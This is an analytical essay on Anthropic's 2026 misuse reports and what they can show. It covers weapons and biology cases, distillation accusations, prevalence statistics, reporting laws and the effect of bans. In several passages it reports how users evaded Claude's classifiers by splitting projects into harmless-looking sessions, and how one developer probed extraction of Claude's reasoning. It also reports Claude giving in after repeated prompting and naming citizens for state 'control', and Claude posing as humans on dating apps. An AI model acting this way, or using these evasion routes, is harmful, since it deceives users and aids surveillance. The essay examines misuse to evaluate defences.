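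Both sides have a point, because the users hid different things. Any scientist in a barred country has to hide their location to use Claude. Telling Claude to keep a toxin's identity vague in a progress report is a stronger warning sign, because access doesn't require it and it seems intended to mislead the report's readers or limit what they learn. However, researchers also keep details from colleagues to protect a patent or an unpublished discovery. None of the five cases contains enough evidence to connect the work to a weapons programme. They are good evidence for Anthropic's more modest conclusion that researchers tied to states it considers a concern routinely evade its controls to get help with dual-use work.

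### How much did Claude help the scientists?

Some virologists think the cases sound more alarming than they are. Kristian Andersen of Scripps Research told *Science* that many, if not all, of the experiments were essentially basic biology, according to Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*. He said researchers often study mutations that have already appeared in nature. Marc Eloit, a retired virologist from the Institut Pasteur quoted by Wain-Hobson, thought scientists could have done everything in the cases without AI. But he also thought AI made such work possible for more people and could lead to new ways of making pathogens more harmful.

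The best independent test of that worry is reassuring about novices. Active Site, an American non-profit, gave 153 people with minimal experience in biology a set of laboratory tasks relevant to producing a virus. Four participants with access to AI models completed the core tasks, compared with five who had only the internet, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The models often gave plausible but wrong answers. But on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting, novices with AI scored 28%, while leading experts without it averaged 22%. This suggests that doing well on a written test with AI doesn't readily lead to success in the laboratory.

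Active Site published its trial in February 2026, before Opus 5 existed, and the people in Anthropic's cases weren't novices. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, is most concerned today about states and organisations with experienced scientists and laboratories, because AI can amplify the expertise they already have (Enikos' *MI5* reports her comments to the *Guardian*). The poxvirus application fits her description because it involved someone who already had access to a high-containment laboratory. That person saved perhaps weeks of writing, but a grant application is still far from a result. A trial comparing experienced virologists with and without a current model would be much more informative about such cases than another trial of beginners.

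Other companies have disclosed little that is comparable. Wain-Hobson cites a BBC article in which Google said someone had asked Gemini for complete instructions for making biological weapons. Such a request is easy to classify, and Anthropic argues that people who state a harmful aim so plainly are probably not very sophisticated. OpenAI's February 2026 threat report focused on scams and influence operations. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for catching and publishing its cases. According to Gounder, Inglesby also told his readers that these efforts were voluntary and that no US policy requires developers to assess their models for such risks.

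### Weapons software and supply

Users' intentions are much clearer in the six conventional-weapons cases in Anthropic's September report, because in several of them users named the weapon, the customer or the target. Governments and United Nations panels have traditionally uncovered such weapons work from recovered hardware and public sources. An AI developer can sometimes see it while engineers are still writing the software.

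| Who Anthropic thinks the users were | What they used Claude for | How far the work got |
|---|---|---|
| A weapons cell in northern Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | A field test of one guided rocket, which appears to have failed |
| Freelance engineers in Russia | Software for a swarm of attack drones | Simulations, and code loaded onto real circuit boards |
| A Chinese defence researcher | Software for jamming and suppressing air defences | Twelve versions |
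| Someone associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer | A specification and proposal for an anti-torpedo system | Many drafts, including a proposal of over 200 pages |
| A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau | Finding suppliers and writing purchasing documents | At least one order that the user described as shipped |
| A Chinese defence intelligence writer with a small team | Research on directed-energy weapons, such as those that use microwaves | Briefings for senior leaders |

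The people in the first four cases already had the engineering knowledge and equipment they needed, and mainly used Claude to save labour. The Yemeni cell ran several copies of Claude Code at once, assigning one to write code, one to do research and one to review the code. The person working on the anti-torpedo system had Claude play a hostile expert and criticise each draft of the proposal, then used the criticism to improve the next one.

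The Yemeni case also shows an unusually direct link between conversations with Claude and a physical weapon. Within hours of the failed test, the cell asked Claude to help work out what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell ever fielded a working weapon, but it found that the cell had built simulation tools that run without Claude, so closing the accounts couldn't remove them.

The Russian engineers designed their drones to choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. They claimed funding from Russia's defence ministry and other state bodies. Anthropic couldn't verify this and judged them to be freelancers. Eight of their nine accounts contained only ordinary freelance work. Partway through the project, the Chinese air-defence researcher changed the software's standard scenario to one with 12 targets in Taiwan. This makes the military purpose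 clear, but doesn't show that China's armed forces used the software or planned to.

### How mundane requests escape a classifier

Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the Yemeni cell's requests but let others through. The cell hid what the software was for and split the work across sessions, so no single session revealed the whole project. Civilian drones also need software to keep them steady and on course, so a request for only that part may look the same whether it comes from a hobbyist or a missile engineer.

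In another case in the report, an Iranian user building surveillance tools made ten openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine. The safeguards worked less consistently when the user broke the project into web-development tasks that seemed harmless and spread them over smaller sessions.

The Moscow procurement manager had little need to disguise individual requests, because honest importers ask for the same things every day. The goods included magnetic sensors, solar wafers and oxygen systems for aircrew, all of which have civilian uses. The manager also had a contract to build a hospital for a Russian National Guard unit. Claude looked for suppliers and intermediaries, wrote price requests in English, Chinese and Russian, and helped collect prices for about 40 items per tender. Anthropic calls the requests "individually mundane" and says this makes weapons procurement particularly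 hard to detect.

An honest buyer could have sent the same price requests as this user, just as attackers and defenders can send a model the same words. But the account also contained briefings for the user's director, which acknowledged that European export controls prevented direct supply and described sending the goods to Russia through another country. Read alongside those briefings, the price requests look like parts of a scheme to evade sanctions. Anthropic still couldn't confirm that every customer belonged to the Russian government or defence industry.

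The Chinese intelligence writer also asked ordinary questions, of the kind a journalist or an investor might ask. The writer used public sources to study foreign microwave weapons, including one that had become public only days earlier, and tried to work out who supplied a key component. The context was again more revealing than the questions. The writer described the job to Claude and asked for briefings meant for restricted circulation among senior Communist Party, military or security officials, details that a more discreet user could have left out.

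Anthropic has since introduced classifiers to detect and block work on high-yield explosives and other weapons. These should help when a request names a weapon or describes a recognisable part of one, but will probably do little about requests that do neither, such as one for the price of solar wafers.

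## How far can the published evidence be trusted?

Readers can draw three conclusions from a threat report: that people misused a model in a certain way, that such misuse is common, and that AI made it more harmful. One well-documented case is enough to show that the misuse happened. To show that it is common, a developer needs a representative sample of use and a way to correct for its classifiers' mistakes. To show that AI made it more harmful, someone has to compare the harm with what the same people would have caused without the model.

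Anthropic's September 2026 report describes an app studio in China that built more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as human members. Over two weeks in April, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages as more than 4,700 invented people, who chatted with at least 25,000 users. The evidence that this deception took place is strong because Anthropic could count the messages in its own records, but the case doesn't show how many other dating apps do the same.

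The harm that Claude added is also hard to judge. Someone who wrote one message a minute for eight hours a day would write 480, so the studio would have needed about 350 people to match Claude's output. That is a reasonable estimate of the labour Claude saved. It doesn't show how many users the studio would have deceived without Claude, because the studio might have sent fewer messages or switched to another model. (It already used other developers' models for other jobs in the same apps.)

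### How a case gets into a report

Misuse passes through several stages before the public reads about it, and each stage changes the mix of cases.

A developer can only document misuse it can see. The Next Web describes Lakana 360, a surveillance platform that monitored about 25 million SIM cards on Mali's three mobile networks. Anthropic believes a consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service built it, using Claude instead of engineers. The finished platform ran on local models, so Anthropic could see the consultant's work on it but not what the intelligence service did with it.

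In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) wrote that reports on AI misuse give only a "brief window", because threat actors would be running their own models within a year. Some did so in 2026, but hackers were still stealing API keys to use Claude, presumably because it was better than anything they could run themselves.

A developer can report only the misuse it detects, so careful criminals are less likely to appear in its reports than careless ones. One of the suspected ShinyHunters criminals carelessly exposed the address of their own server and several of their access tokens. In the dating scheme, by contrast, no single exchange revealed the deception or the payments, and the instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play app.

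Detection also depends on where the developer looks. Anthropic searches for people who evade its ban on users in China, Russia and Iran, and has specifically reviewed the activity of institutions linked to states it considers adversaries. A scammer in the United States who pays with their own credit card triggers none of these checks. The large number of Chinese, Russian and Iranian cases in the reports therefore partly reflects Anthropic's rules. In a passage quoted by Schneier, OpenAI judged that four of the ten cases in its June 2025 report probably came from China, but this doesn't mean that 40% of all misuse comes from China.

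Finally, the developer chooses which cases to investigate and publish, so the published cases may not show how common each kind of misuse is. Suppose that 10,000 groups misuse a model, of which 9,900 send spam and 100 break into computer networks. The developer detects half of each, or 4,950 spammers and 50 hackers. It investigates 50 of the spammers and 40 of the hackers, then publishes the most novel cases, two about spammers and eight about hackers. Hackers are 1% of the groups misusing the model but 80% of the published cases, even though every published case is true.

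Anthropic says the cases it publishes are not typical, so published reports may make ordinary misuse look more sophisticated than it is. They may also understate how serious misuse is, because the most skilled actors may go undetected.

### Why flags don't show how common misuse is

Classifiers score far more conversations than investigators can read, so the share they flag might look like a better measure. But most flags are wrong when misuse is rare. A developer can try to correct for this. Let r be the share of conversations that a classifier flags, b the true rate of misuse, c the share of misuse that the classifier catches and f its false-positive rate. The flags consist of the misuse it catches and the harmless conversations it wrongly flags, so

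r = bc + (1 − b)f

Solving for b gives

b = (r − f) / (c − f)

or, in words, true rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate).

In the earlier example of 10 million conversations, the classifier flagged 0.10095% of them, caught 95% of the misuse and had a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The formula correctly gives a true misuse rate of 1 in 100,000.

However, the developer has to know the false-positive rate very precisely. If it believed the rate was 0.09% when it was actually 0.1%, the formula would give about 1 in 8,700, more than eleven times too high. If it believed the rate was 0.11%, the formula would give a negative amount of misuse.

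Measuring the false-positive rate precisely enough would require checking a very large number of harmless conversations. A random sample of 400,000 would give a margin of error of about 0.01 percentage points, barely enough to tell a rate of 0.09% from 0.1%. Reducing the margin to half the true rate of misuse would require checking more than 150 million.

The developer would get a much better estimate by having people review the flags. If reviewers went through all 10,095 flags in the example and confirmed 95, the developer could divide 95 by the detection rate of 95% and get 100 cases, without knowing the false-positive rate. It would still have to estimate how much misuse the classifier missed. If the classifier caught only half, the 95 confirmed cases would imply 190 in total, and the estimate of 100 would be off by a factor of 1.9, which is a large error but much smaller than an elevenfold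 one.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. As with Anthropic's ban totals, better detection can look like an increase in misuse, and misuse seems to fall when attackers learn to evade a classifier.

### When the accused are competitors

A company's interests matter most when it accuses its competitors. In the last chapter of its September report, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI developers of "illicit distillation". Distillation means training a model on the answers of a more capable one, which is cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. Anthropic considers the method legitimate and uses it on its own models, but it objects to developers who secretly copy another company's model on a large scale without permission.

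According to Anthropic, the Chinese developers reached Claude through proxy services that opened thousands of accounts with false identities, stolen cards and stolen API keys. The developers especially wanted Claude's reasoning traces, the text it produces while working through a problem, because a model trained on them can learn the method as well as the answer. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and presented its replies as their own models'. In ten days, Moonshot allegedly passed on almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

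The table shows the number of exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to each developer. The daily averages are based on Anthropic's totals and on the assumption that "between May and July" covers all three months.

| Developer | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
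| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Anthropic gives no totals for the other two, SenseTime and MiniMax. The totals it does give cover different periods, so ranking the companies by them is misleading. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high.

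The total of about 190 million counts exchanges, not training examples. When Moonshot passed a customer's request to Claude, the exchange served the customer, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of these exchanges. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already copied.

Anthropic's figures for Alibaba have also changed quickly. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* covers a June letter in which Anthropic told two US senators that Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. If that figure and the September total are complete, Alibaba generated at least 122 million more in the next eight weeks, or about 2.2 million a day. That rate is possible, since Anthropic puts the campaign's peak at nearly 3 million a day. But Anthropic may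 also have attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after sending the letter. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which makes it harder to divide the traffic between companies.

The evidence is also stronger for some developers than for others. SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software, so Anthropic could see what the software was for. The case against MiniMax relies more on inference. Anthropic says MiniMax set up a shell company that sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and that this "suggests" a plan to collect the exchanges for training. Anthropic also thinks Xiaomi may have offered a free trial of its own model to gather conversations that it could replay through Claude. Its main reason is that most of the copying began as the trial was ending.

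### What Anthropic stood to gain

NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* points out that cheaper rival models could undercut Anthropic as it prepares to sell shares to the public. Anthropic also wants legislation, and in its June letter it asked Congress to penalise Chinese developers for distillation, close loopholes that give them access to advanced American chips, and help American AI companies share information about threats.

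Critics accuse Anthropic of a double standard because it has faced similar complaints about its own training data. Fortune (2026) discussed the company's first public accusations, made in February, alongside its $1.5 billion settlement with authors who alleged that it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. Music publishers are also suing Anthropic over song lyrics, which it maintains it used lawfully.

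People also disagree about whether distillation is theft. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several AI experts called the American government's accusations "political" or "reckless". They pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output and said that officials had offered no evidence.

The charge of double standards is a good reason to doubt Anthropic's moral position, but it has little bearing on whether the Chinese developers did what Anthropic describes. The copyright question also doesn't excuse the alleged use of stolen cards and API keys. Anthropic's interests are a better reason for caution about which cases it publishes, what it calls them and how it presents the totals.

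Some of Anthropic's disclosures also reflect badly on its own defences. It reports that one developer sent more than 12,000 requests looking for ways to extract Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the developer used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Anthropic might have left this out if it only wanted to impress investors. But if it wants the government to act, it has a reason to show that it can't stop the problem alone.

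### Denials and corroboration

Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi didn't immediately respond, according to NDTV Profit. In July, Moonshot had attributed Kimi K3's performance to original changes in the model's design, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

When an American official claimed in July that Moonshot had copied Claude Fable 5, Moonshot employee Randy Xian gave a more specific rebuttal. According to Shen, Xian joked that the company must have set a world record, because K3 came out 15 days after Fable became publicly available. That would be too little time to train such a model from scratch, though a developer could add copied material late in training. The rebuttal also doesn't address Anthropic's September accusations, which mainly concern the older Opus models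 and cover a period starting in May.

In July, China's Commerce Ministry rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the ministry's statement. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that in September the ministry said the accusations reflected American "anxiety and double standards".

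Some of Anthropic's critics have interests of their own. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes Tian Feng, who called Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused less than three months after the article.

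The American government supports Anthropic's account. On 8 September, two days before Anthropic published its report, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Anthropic named all of them except StepFun, and also named Xiaomi and SenseTime.

The U.S. agencies' advisory on Chinese distillation of frontier AI models relies partly on the AI industry's own disclosures and is part of a wider government effort against distillation, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It therefore isn't fully independent confirmation of the industry's claims. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions over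 the practice. SecureWorld also notes that the agencies inferred the Chinese government's "awareness" of the distillation campaigns without presenting direct evidence that it was involved.

Some details in the advisory should be treated with caution. It claims that DeepSeek's campaign fed the training of its V3 and R1 models, and lists Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 among the targets. DeepSeek first released V3 and R1 in December 2024 and January 2025, before either of those targets existed, so the two targets could have helped only with later versions. The agencies also accuse Moonshot of using Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. Anthropic's report mentions only one distillation case that involved its Fable or Mythos models, and it describes Zhipu, not Moonshot, as trying to copy Fable. The agencies may have had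 other evidence, but the report doesn't confirm that Moonshot used Fable 5.

Other American developers have made similar complaints. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' answers, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. Lawfare, a site on national security law, reports that Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries to Gemini. These companies' accounts are useful because they draw on traffic that Anthropic can't see, but the companies compete with the same Chinese developers.

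The best independent evidence comes from China. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). These documents describe researchers using American models to produce training material and companies building software to automate the process. The people who wrote them had no reason to help Anthropic. But much of this activity may be smaller and more open than the campaigns Anthropic describes, and the documents don't confirm Anthropic's counts.

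Unnamed sources also told Reuters that safeguards against distillation had helped delay Zhipu's next major model, according to The Business Times. If the sources are right, Zhipu had been relying significantly on distillation.

Together, these sources are strong evidence that Chinese developers have trained models on the output of American ones. Anthropic's exact counts, and its claim that Moonshot and DeepSeek deceived their customers, depend much more on its own records. It is even harder to know how much the copying improved any particular model. Anthropic cites its own research showing that distillation can greatly improve a model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. That makes it plausible that the Chinese models benefited, but doesn't show how much of Kimi K3's performance came from Claude.

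Moonshot's customers could help settle one part of the dispute. Anthropic says the requests Moonshot passed on included code and working passwords from several large Chinese companies. A customer who recognised this material as their own input to Kimi could confirm that it had reached Anthropic.

### How outsiders can check the other cases

Microsoft provides one of the best outside checks on Anthropic's hacking cases. Anthropic reports that the Russian group GTG-20006 broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and used that access to reach the devices of people it wanted to spy on. Microsoft's July account describes the same method, under the name CaptiveCrunch. Because Microsoft published first, Anthropic could have drawn on its account, but the match is still good evidence that the operation was real. The match doesn't confirm how much of the work Claude did, which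 only Anthropic's records can show.

Google's discoveries on attackers' servers are independent evidence that other hackers use AI agents in the way Anthropic describes.

Indicators let many more people check a case. For the dating scheme, Anthropic listed web domains, a network address and the names of ten apps, and gave Apple and Google further details privately. A researcher could look for the apps, compare their code and trace who registered the domains. This could show that one company ran all the apps, but it would be harder to prove that Claude wrote the messages. One of the main complaints about Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 was that it lacked such information.

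Victims could confirm the damage, but Anthropic usually doesn't name them. Its September report mentions an airline whose attackers reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records, and an energy company whose attackers claimed they could control the electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Without the names, journalists can't ask the companies what happened. The missing name matters more for the energy company, because the claim came from the hackers, and hackers often exaggerate their successes.

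A prosecution would test the evidence more thoroughly, because the defendant's lawyers could examine the conversations and dispute the attribution. Prosecutions will probably remain rare, because many of the people in these reports live in countries that are unlikely to extradite them. A civil case can test the evidence in a similar way. If British Columbia's lawsuit over the Tumbler Ridge shooting makes OpenAI's chat logs public, people can compare them with the company's account.

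### What the law requires developers to report

Laws in the European Union and two US states require some AI developers to report serious incidents, but those laws cover little of the misuse described in threat reports.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These include incidents that directly or indirectly cause a death, serious harm to health or property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The definition depends mainly on the outcome, so it can include misuse by a user, but a failed plot or a propaganda campaign that nobody read probably wouldn't qualify. The Act doesn't require developers to publish the cases they report.

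Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires many online services to publish figures on their moderation decisions, along with indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate. These are closer to the inputs for the prevalence formula, but companies don't have to estimate how much misuse they missed.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law covers harm from catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It counts a cyberattack only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight. Hackers chose the targets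 in Anthropic's major cases, so those cases would probably fall outside the law regardless of how much data they stole.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report.

Child sexual abuse material is an exception to this focus on disasters. US federal law requires online services to report any apparent case they find, however small, which helps explain why OpenAI and Anthropic publish detailed figures on it.

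None of these laws gives independent researchers a general right to study misuse in users' conversations. The EU's AI Office can demand documents from a developer and test its model, but testing a model doesn't show how people use it. The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms and search engines. Lawmakers designed the act mainly for services such as social media, and how far it covers private conversations with a chatbot is unclear. Most outsiders still need an invitation from the developer to get access, such as the one Anthropic gave to the teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR.

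### Is voluntary reporting good enough?

Critics of voluntary reporting object that the developer controls too much of the evidence. It chooses the cases, the wording and the publication date, and can stop publishing at any time. Each company also uses its own categories, so readers can't add up the cases or compare developers. A developer can put a complaint about its competitors in the same document as evidence on weapons, and readers may trust both equally. The American agencies recommend that companies share more information, which could help them check each other's findings. But SecureWorld notes that the agencies don't specify who would organise this or what legal protection the companies would have.

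Defenders of these reports can reply that the public would know much less without them. The new laws probably wouldn't have required Anthropic to disclose the biology cases, the dating scheme or most of the hacking. Anthropic says it has a responsibility to publish cases of misuse, and that its reports help other developers recognise similar activity and give governments and civil society a clearer view of new threats. It also argues that AI companies can see some threats that governments can't. A company that reports voluntarily can describe cases it doesn't fully understand, as Anthropic did with the scientists whose intentions it couldn't establish. If it risked a penalty for every error or omission, its lawyers might advise it to disclose only what the law required.

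The defenders are right that rules about disasters can't replace threat reports. Without those reports, the public would lose information such as the biology cases. This supports letting companies publish more than the law requires, but it doesn't justify also letting them decide whether anyone outside can check the basic figures.

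## Does monitoring reduce misuse, and do blocking and documenting help each other?

Even if every published case were accurate, readers wouldn't know whether closing the accounts had prevented any harm. A banned user keeps their skills, their equipment and whatever the model has already made for them. Anthropic acknowledges that banning the consultant who built Mali's phone surveillance platform stopped the consultant's design work but not the platform, which the end user had already deployed.

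### Where banned users go

Some banned users open new accounts. The operator of the platform for life scientists was back on Claude within days, and the Tumbler Ridge shooter had a second ChatGPT account. Anthropic expects the Bangladeshi propagandist, who had already used 29 accounts, to try again, so it has built detections around the propagandist's habits. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to get around a ban with another account and other people to give them access. This makes a second ban easy to justify, but Anthropic can impose one only if it recognises the person.

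Others turn to a different model, as the life scientists' platform did when it sent a competitor the requests that Claude would refuse. According to Help Net Security, Google found a China-linked espionage group that could use Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex to write attack programs and deceptive emails. If one company bans such a group, the group can still use the other two companies' models.

Hackers can also run models where no developer can see their activity. SiliconANGLE reports that Google suspects another group with alleged links to China of running open-weight models inside cloud systems the group had broken into. If the group did this to avoid monitoring, monitoring made its activity harder to see without stopping it.

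Criminologists call it displacement when enforcement in one place moves crime somewhere else. With AI models, displacement is hard to distinguish from one person ordinarily using several models. For example, Anthropic found a person producing Kenyan political tweets after OpenAI passed on a tip about repeat offending on its own service. If the same person was misusing both services, they may have come to Claude after losing ChatGPT accounts or used both all along.

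### Stolen keys and unofficial resellers

Some people reach a model through another customer's account. Anthropic points out that a thief can sell a stolen API key or use it to run attacks that are billed and attributed to the owner. The French-speaking activist used stolen keys for a month, mixing requests with the owners' own. To the developer, this looks like a known customer sending more requests. Closing the account would punish the victim, so the developer has to work out which requests aren't the customer's and get the key replaced.

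Google calls this kind of theft LLMjacking, after "large language model". In 2026 it investigated cases at financial, retail, technology and transport companies. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, fraudulent charges in some cases exceeded $100,000 in a single day, and at some organisations they reached $1 million before the thieves lost access.

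Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes how one group steals access to AI models and another sells it to subscribers. One service charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of leading models, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. One of the service's suppliers used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million. The service would need about 16,000 monthly subscriptions to earn that much, so it could hardly charge so little if it paid for the computing itself.

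Even heavy use can go unnoticed for weeks. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that for about three weeks, an attacker used a key stolen from METR. METR estimated that the credits used would have been worth about $600,000.

Bans probably lead some people to buy stolen access, but it isn't clear how many. *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024), by the security company Sysdig, found that some thieves wanted free access for themselves, while others sold it to people banned by AI services or to buyers in sanctioned countries. Many buyers may never have had an account of their own. When a ban does lead someone to buy stolen access, a business that had nothing to do with the original misuse pays for that person's use.

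Some unofficial sellers also cheat their customers. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, and stole their login details to sell to other resellers. The $60 service has had several outages, probably because victims discovered the thefts and cancelled their keys. People who use these services to evade a ban therefore get something less reliable than an ordinary account, which is a modest success for enforcement.

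### Signs that enforcement has some effect

Google considers the cost of leading models and computing power one of the main barriers for threat actors who want to use AI, according to Help Net Security. Enforcement can raise that cost. Biometric Update reports that the average advertised price of a stolen AI account more than doubled during 2026, even though more sellers were advertising. Prices would rise if developers were making accounts harder to keep, because banned users would need replacements. But better models would also increase demand, and sellers may have started to offer more valuable accounts, so the price rise is only weak evidence that enforcement works.

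Some attempts failed, such as one criminal's efforts to reach an unreleased Claude model, though ordinary security probably did more to prevent this than the monitoring of conversations. Google also disabled the accounts and other assets of a China-linked espionage group that was trying to design an automated hacking system with Gemini. The group had only made attempts by then, but it could have continued with another company's model.

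Safeguards may also keep people on weaker models, as Anthropic believes happened with the bird flu researcher. Anthropic found no hacking on Fable or Mythos between December 2025 and August 2026, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic released Fable 5 only in June, so the public couldn't use it for most of those nine months, and the finding covers only the hacking that Anthropic detected.

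Banning users can reduce harm even if most of them carry on, because it can delay them, raise their costs or push them to weaker models. Suppose a developer bans 100 scammers who each defraud ten people a month. Fifty return with new accounts and defraud as many people as before. Thirty switch to a weaker model and defraud five people each. Twenty go back to working without AI and defraud two each. The number of victims falls from 1,000 a month to 690. This invented example shows why neither the number of bans nor the share of users who return is a good measure of what enforcement achieves.

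### What a proper test would compare

A proper test would compare the harm people do after enforcement with the harm they would have done without it, wherever they do it. A developer can't measure this by counting violations on its own service, because a scammer who moves to another model disappears from the count.

Random assignment would give the fairest comparison. Leaving hackers alone as a comparison group would be indefensible, but a developer could test different responses to minor misuse such as spam. It could randomly give first-time violators a warning, a temporary restriction or a ban, then check how many were still sending spam three months later. To do that, it would have to look for the spam itself or ask other developers whether the same people had turned up on their services.

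For more serious misuse, a developer could introduce a new safeguard in stages. Suppose it adds a scam classifier for one language a few months before another. At the start, people report 1,000 scams a month in each language. Reports then fall to 700 in the first language and 950 in the second. The obvious estimate is that the classifier prevented 250 scams a month, the difference between a fall of 300 and a fall of 50.

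But if reports would have fallen to 900 in each language anyway, and the classifier led scammers to move 50 scams from the first language to the second, then it prevented only 150 reports. There would have been 1,800 without it, and there were 1,650 with it. The estimate of 250 wrongly counts the 50 displaced scams as prevented, and counts them a second time because they add to reports in the second language, which is used for comparison.

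### From a case to a new rule

A ban may achieve little on its own but still produce information that improves later enforcement. In 2025 an Iranian group that Google calls MUDDYCOAST asked Gemini for help with a script that contained encryption keys and the addresses of servers controlling the group's malicious software. Refusing the request would have affected only that script, but according to iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says*, the keys and addresses made it possible to disrupt the group's campaign more widely.

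Anthropic also uses its cases to build new detections. It found the propagandist in Bangui through a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the mercenary group, and then built automated detections based on that user's behaviour. In another case, a user linked to Chinese security agencies asked for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese state's term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first, but after further prompting it produced guidance naming ten private citizens for the authorities to "control". A count of refusals would have recorded the first answer as a success. Anthropic says it is using what it learned to develop safeguards and train its models.

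These examples show that documentation leads to new detections, but not how well those detections work. A better measure would be how many account bans each new detection led to, and how many of those bans were upheld on appeal.

Cases can also influence the rules. Anthropic published a new usage policy on 8 October 2026, which took effect on 12 November and replaced a version from September 2025. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* attributed the 2025 revision to the models' growing capabilities and changes in how people used them, and Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* linked it to the risks of agents.

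The new policy's section on deceptive political and commercial campaigns forbids using Claude to run fake personas, hide who is paying for a message, or publish through supposedly independent websites. It also forbids building tools for such campaigns or selling them as a service. According to Search Engine Journal's *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers*, Anthropic connects the section to cases in its September report, including the French advertising agency's fake news sites. The old policy already banned fake accounts and fake news sites, but the rules were scattered across several sections. In a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?*, Anthropic says it "consolidated those rules".

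The weapons rule now explicitly covers fitting weapons to drones and the software and components that make weapons work. The Insider's *Anthropic запретила грубое общение с ИИ Claude* reports that Anthropic cited repeated attempts to use Claude for weapons guidance and control software as the reason. The September cases included the Yemeni cell's rocket software and the Russian engineers' drone software.

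The policy forbids both tracking people without their consent and building or improving surveillance tools. The ban on tools clearly covers the Malian consultant, who had Claude design the software but not analyse the files it produced on people. The policy also lets Anthropic agree different restrictions with certain government customers, so the limits on state surveillance may vary between governments.

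Anthropic banned the accounts in these cases before the new rules took effect. The cases may therefore have improved the wording, but it's too early to know whether the wording will reduce misuse. Clearer rules are unlikely to stop a spy, but they might stop an advertising agency if its lawyers or clients read the policy.

The update also relaxed some rules. According to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*, Anthropic dropped its blanket ban on personalised campaign targeting, so campaigns can, for example, prepare voter information in different languages. Evidence from monitoring may have contributed to this change, since most of the election activity that Anthropic removed in 2024 was general campaigning.

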